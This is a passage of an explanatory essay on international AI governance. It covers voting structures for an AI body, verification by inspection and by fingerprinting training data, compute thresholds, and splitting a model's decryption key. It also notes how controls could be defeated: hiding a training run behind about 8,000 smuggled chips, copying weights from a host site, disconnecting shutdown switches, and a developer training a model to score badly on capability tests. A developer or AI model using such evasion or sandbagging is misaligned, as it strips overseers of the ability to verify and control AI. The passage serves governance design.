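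But the panel cannot make a developer answer its questions. The most important evidence about frontier models comes from tests that companies run before release, and American companies hold most of it. The panel can still assess published research for countries that have no experts of their own. Malawi's health ministry, for example, could use a panel report to question a supplier's promises, but not to obtain a better model or delay a dangerous one.

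### Should companies and civil groups have votes?

Governments would need AI companies' cooperation to carry out their decisions, and giving the companies a formal role might help secure it. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, is the best-known attempt to share decisions with companies and civil groups. Its board has 16 voting members. A nominating committee drawn from the organisation's groups chooses eight. Bodies that represent ordinary users, domain-name businesses, national domain managers and the managers of internet addresses choose seven more, and the chief executive has the last seat.

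Governments have no vote on ICANN's board. They give advice through a committee, and if they all agree, the board can reject their advice only with at least 60% of its votes. In 2012 the company Amazon applied to run websites ending in ".amazon", and countries in the Amazon region objected. Brazil and Peru persuaded other governments to join them in advising against the application in 2013, and ICANN turned it down the next year. But an independent panel sided with the company in 2017, and ICANN let the application proceed in 2019 despite the two countries' objections.

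In 2020 ICANN also blocked a private investment firm from buying the organisation that manages ".org" addresses, after charities protested that the new owner might raise prices. California's attorney general had urged ICANN, a Californian non-profit, to refuse the sale, so the charities had a powerful government on their side.

ICANN offers an encouraging example of a leader giving up control. The US Commerce Department supervised ICANN's main technical function until 2016, when it voluntarily gave up that role. It had insisted that no government-led organisation could take its place. A leader may therefore find it easier to hand power to a mixed group than to an assembly of states in which its rivals have votes.

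The comparison with AI is weak in two respects. Companies that manage domain names need ICANN, because an address is useless if half the world's computers do not recognise it, but AI developers can sell their models without any common system. ICANN is also slow. It accepted applications for new domain endings in 2012 and scheduled the next round for 2026.

The Partnership on AI is closer to the subject but has much less power, because its members can ignore the recommendations it publishes. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016 to bring companies together with researchers and civil society groups, and promised the two sides equal representation on its board.

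Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the partnership in October 2020. In its resignation letter, it wrote that the partnership had not changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society groups regularly. It also saw a shrinking role for such groups inside the partnership. Access Now wanted to ban facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and companies that sold such technology were unlikely to endorse a ban.

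This is one member's judgement, and the partnership has done useful work. A month after the resignation it launched a public database of AI incidents, which helps developers learn from one another's failures. But the resignation suggests that the number of seats a group holds is a poor measure of its influence. Companies know what their unreleased models can do, and they can pay staff to attend every meeting. A small charity might send one person who has several other responsibilities. If the charity leaves in protest, the companies lose some credibility but can carry on as before.

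Votes give outside groups more protection when the organisation's decisions matter. At the ILO's annual conference, each country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate, and each delegate votes individually. Adopting a new labour convention takes two-thirds of the votes cast. If everyone votes, the governments have only half the votes even when they all agree, so they also need the support of a third of the employers' and workers' delegates combined.

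An AI organisation could use a similar system, with developers in place of employers and the public in place of workers. However, nearly every country has employers and trade unions, while only a few have frontier developers, so Malawi's developer delegate might come from the local office of an American company. It's also unclear who could speak for the public. Trade unions have members who elect their leaders, but many civil society groups answer mainly to their donors, and some AI policy groups receive money from people who own shares in AI companies.

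A workable compromise would vary voting rights by the kind of decision. Developers could vote on technical standards, such as the format of an incident report, because they understand the details and have to apply the standards. They should not vote on whether their own models are safe enough to release or how much of their profit to share. Independent experts and civil groups could vote on those questions alongside governments, if the experts and groups disclosed who paid them and the organisation covered the cost of taking part for groups from poorer countries.

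## How could members check each other and protect the models?

A government that loses a vote may ignore the result. It could train a forbidden model in secret, steal the shared model, or seize the computers that run it. Inspections can deter secret training, but they do little against a member that already has the shared model in its own data centres. Protecting that model depends on who holds the weights, the keys and the computers.

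### What can inspectors see?

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examine which AI agreements states could check under deliberately difficult conditions. They assume that a developer can split a training run among many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and spy agencies use AI for work they want to keep secret.

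States that pool money and chips in a joint project can already check it, because they can see how it uses them. They can't yet check whether another country's data centres follow rules about AI training, although Harack and colleagues think that about five years of serious work would make this possible. MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would both need this second, harder kind of check, because their members would also have to stop frontier training everywhere else.

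| What to observe | Method | Available now? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, tracking from the factory, counts on site | Yes | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is computing |
| Data centres and power supply | Satellite images, records of construction | Yes | Small sites, and the purpose of large ones |
| Staff | Interviews, protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Witnesses whom the government keeps away |
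| Declared training runs | Company logs that an auditor checks | Yes, but easy to falsify | Mislabelled or unlisted work |
| Computations | Security features in some leading AI chips | Partly | Older chips, and tampering by skilled attackers |
| Network traffic | Recording devices in the data centre's network | Needs new hardware | Unknown until someone tests it at scale |

A satellite can show roughly how large a data centre is, but not whether its chips are training a model or forecasting the weather. Spies may learn more, though a government that publishes what they found risks exposing them. Nuclear arms agreements relied on such one-sided methods until 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites.

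*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the nuclear inspectors' methods to see what it offers for AI. One difference is that a finished computation leaves no material for inspectors to weigh, as they can with uranium.

Inspectors could still usefully check the building, machines and cables in a data centre, and they would probably learn few secrets by walking through it. But the world has millions of AI chips, too many to inspect often. Harack and colleagues propose that inspectors check all the hardware at the start, return when someone repairs it or suspects cheating, and make some random visits. Governments could make inspections easier by keeping military equipment out of these data centres.

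### Checking a computation without reading it

Suppose a treaty forbids training on certain data about pathogens. A laboratory says it has complied but won't show its methods to a rival country. Harack and colleagues describe a system that could settle the matter:

1. As the laboratory trains its model, its computers produce a short fingerprint of every file they use. The fingerprint does not reveal the file, but any change to the file would change the fingerprint.
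2. The laboratory gives the fingerprints to the inspectors.
3. It later sends the files to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and guard together.
4. Computers there recalculate the fingerprints to confirm that the files are genuine, then run the inspectors' tests.
5. The inspectors learn whether the run passed, and the laboratory does not learn what the tests were.

The laboratory could cheat at the start by leaving some of its work off the record. One safeguard is confidential computing, a feature of some leading AI chips that runs a program in a sealed area and certifies which program it ran. Researchers still need to find out how well this feature would resist a government's best hackers.

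The other safeguard is a set of devices that fingerprint all traffic on the data centre's network. Ordinary chip factories could make them, and the two countries could build them together. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install such devices within months, though they say the cost and difficulty of doing so at scale are unknown. Adding new security features to the AI chips themselves would take years. It would also require each country to trust the other's chips, because nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

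Inspectors would only have to test a sample of jobs. If a cheat split a forbidden run into 1,000 small jobs and inspectors tested a random 1% of all jobs, they would almost certainly pick at least one of the 1,000. If they recognised only one in ten of the forbidden jobs they tested, their chance of catching the cheat would fall to about 63%. These odds don't apply to a data centre that the inspectors don't know about.

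The system works best for questions that a computer can answer with yes or no. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much harder other questions are. METR, an independent evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave it extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on redacted evidence. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained quite uncertain about what much of that evidence meant.

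Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. This could make the company's statements more credible to Americans. But the Chinese government would probably want evaluators it had chosen itself, and Anthropic would have more reason to keep secrets from those evaluators.

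### What is wrong with a compute limit?

Many proposed agreements count the operations in a training run, because computation is easier to measure than a model's ability. Intelsat for AGI, for example, would require members to get permission for any run above 10^27 operations, a threshold the project could change.

Kaplan disclosed in December that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, though some of them advanced the frontier. A member of Intelsat for AGI could have trained any of those models without permission, because each used less than a tenth of the limit.

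A country could also hide a run of that size. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 8,000 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in a year. On Epoch's median estimate, those 8,000 chips would be just over 1% of the number smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. If each chip and its cooling needed 1.4 kilowatts, the cluster would draw about 11 megawatts, which would not stand out among ordinary data centres.

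backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, saw a problem for Plan A, a proposed international agreement. Plan A would make progress in algorithms public and rely on monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit it. If smaller clusters are enough, that publicity becomes dangerous. Another user replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest, such as Fable, which might have used 3 × 10^26 operations. That is a fair reading, but it buys little time. At the sixfold annual gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate, such a model would take 5 × 10^25 a year later.

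Since June, Anthropic has recommended that American regulation use a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs of training compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently than most developers, so the lower threshold might affect it more.

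David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations would impose costs on smaller developers and help richer ones. He says in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models. Anthropic's disclosure a few days later weakens that comparison, but the cost is a real concern. Apertus, the Swiss public model, took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so a successor that took twice as many would exceed the threshold.

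Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a stronger model, but it does not reflect what the model later gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. According to figures in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3.

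Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it is. The paper still supports limits on loss as one part of a wider system.

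Anthropic would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model, the model's ability to escape monitoring, and the share of AI research that AI does. This combination is better than any single number, but much harder to write into a treaty. Governments can agree more easily on how to count computing operations than on how capable a model is, especially if a developer can train its model to do badly on the tests.

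### The petition for tools to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI could advance faster than people can control it if it begins to automate AI research. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

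The petition does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it does not propose a limit or a way to enforce one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape its wording. Asking for tools is easy for a company, and the leading companies could benefit from rules that held back their rivals. But the petition also makes it harder for them to object later that inspections are unnecessary.

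Some people want the companies to start on their own. John Schulman, a signatory and chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hopes laboratories will begin designing the tools before the government gets involved. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also asked the companies to coordinate directly.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Dean and Larsen describe a method in which each company would log how many chip-hours every job used, along with details such as the user, the model and the data. An independent auditor would check the log. Companies would then move chips away from research that makes AI more capable. In one example, a company cuts such research from 66% to 20% of its compute and uses 51% to serve customers.

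The basic audit would not stop a company determined to cheat, but Dean and Larsen argue that further measures could keep the error to about 6%. In a blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They don't think this would be enough to make AI safe and would use the year to negotiate something more durable.

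### Splitting the key to a model

Inspections would not stop a member from taking a model that it already hosts. Intelsat for AGI would therefore encrypt its models' weights and divide control among its nine founders, so that at least six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Forethought proposes this only "if technically feasible".

The key can be divided using a standard method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. For example, suppose the key is 7 and any two members should be able to recover it. Someone draws a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step to the right. The first member receives the height after one step, 10, the second receives 13 and the third 16. Any two members can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 7. A member with only one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through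 that point can start at any height.

To require six of the nine founders, the scheme replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine. Any six founders can rebuild the curve and read off the key. Five founders know no more about the key than an outsider, because they can draw a curve through their points for every possible key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that makes every key equally likely.

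Under this scheme the United States would hold 52% of the votes but only one of the nine shares of the decryption key. Decrypting a model would take six shares, so even with its closest intelligence partners, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the United States would still need Germany, Japan, the Netherlands or South Korea. Those four countries could together block decryption. But if any four founders lost their shares, nobody could recover the key.

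Splitting the key among the six founders protects a model in storage much better than one that answers millions of requests a day. Chips normally calculate with decrypted weights, so the founders have to rebuild the key on a working computer to use the model, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy the key or the weights. Cryptographers can compute on encrypted data, but their methods have been far too slow for large models.

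Confidential computing would help, because a chip could decrypt the weights only inside its sealed area and only for a program the founders had approved. But the host has the chip in its own building and can attack it with laboratory equipment. Half the project's compute would be on American soil, and American companies design most AI chips, so the United States would have the best opportunity to copy the model and the most expertise.

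The network devices could also limit how fast data leaves the building. A model with a trillion one-byte weights could be sent out in about 13 minutes over a connection of ten billion bits a second. A limit of one million bytes a second would stretch this to nearly 12 days, while still allowing a large volume of text through. The limit would hinder a hacker abroad more than a host government, which could carry the file out on a disk.

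Members could also place different parts of the model in different countries, so that no host has all of it. Data would then have to cross several borders to produce each word or part of a word in an answer, and any one country could stop the service by disconnecting its part.

### Do more members mean more ways in?

Forethought lists weaker information security as a drawback of an international project, because more people and governments take part. How much weaker it would be depends on what each member holds. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of breaking into any one member's site, and breaking into one site does not make the others easier to break into.

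| What the sites hold | Chance that the thief gets the model |
|---|---|
| One site holds a complete copy | 10% |
| Nine sites each hold a complete copy | 61% |
| Nine sites each hold one share of the key, and six are enough | 0.006% |

Adding members can make the key safer, but adding data centres that run the complete model makes theft more likely. The last row assumes that the thief already has the encrypted weights and that the founders never rebuild the key on a computer the thief can reach. It also understates the risk if every member uses the same software, because one flaw could expose all nine shares.

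Intelsat for AGI would spread its data centres across the founding countries, which increases the risk of theft but reduces the risk of seizure. If every computer were in Texas, the American government could seize the whole project. With half of them abroad, the other founders would still have somewhere to run the model.

MacAskill would also give the leaders of every founding country access to shutdown switches, mainly to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once AGI exists. If any one founder could use the switch, a hacked or panicking government could shut down a service that hospitals everywhere relied on. If each founder had a 1% chance of wrongly shutting it down each year, the overall chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 9% a year. Requiring two founders to act together would cut this to about 0.3%, if their mistakes were independent, and a country that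 saw a real seizure would still need only one other founder to agree.

A host that planned a seizure would first disconnect the switch. A licence that expired every few days would be harder to defeat, because the chips would stop unless the other founders renewed it. Harack and colleagues note that the location of the licensing systems would affect how states judge the risk of another member leaving. Neither a switch nor a licence would work on a copy of a model that someone had moved to other machines, and American companies own many suitable machines.

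### How much cheating is too much?

An agreement can work without perfect inspections. In the technology-sharing game, some bargains held even when the leader could not see the laggard's research at all. How much cheating members can tolerate depends on what they are trying to prevent.

If members only want to slow AI down, they can tolerate quite a lot of error in their checks. Suppose that the 6% error in Dean and Larsen's audit is a share of a company's total compute. A company with a 15% cap on capability research could then use 21% without being caught. It would exceed that cap by two-fifths but still use much less than the 66% in the example without a slowdown.

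The same 6% error could defeat a ban on training a particular kind of model. In a company with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, 6% is 30,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in just over three months. If one such model could help someone make a biological weapon, inspectors would have to find much smaller projects, and the computing power those projects needed would keep falling as algorithms improved.

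A pause falls between these cases. If a joint project paused with a one-year lead and a secret rival advanced at a tenth of the normal pace, the rival would need ten years to catch up, or two years at half the normal pace. Members could accept some hidden research as long as they expected to discover it well before the rival caught up and could then resume their own work.

Members could not accept the theft of the project's best model on the same terms. A rival that copied the weights would catch up at once, and the other members might not find out until it had begun to train a successor.
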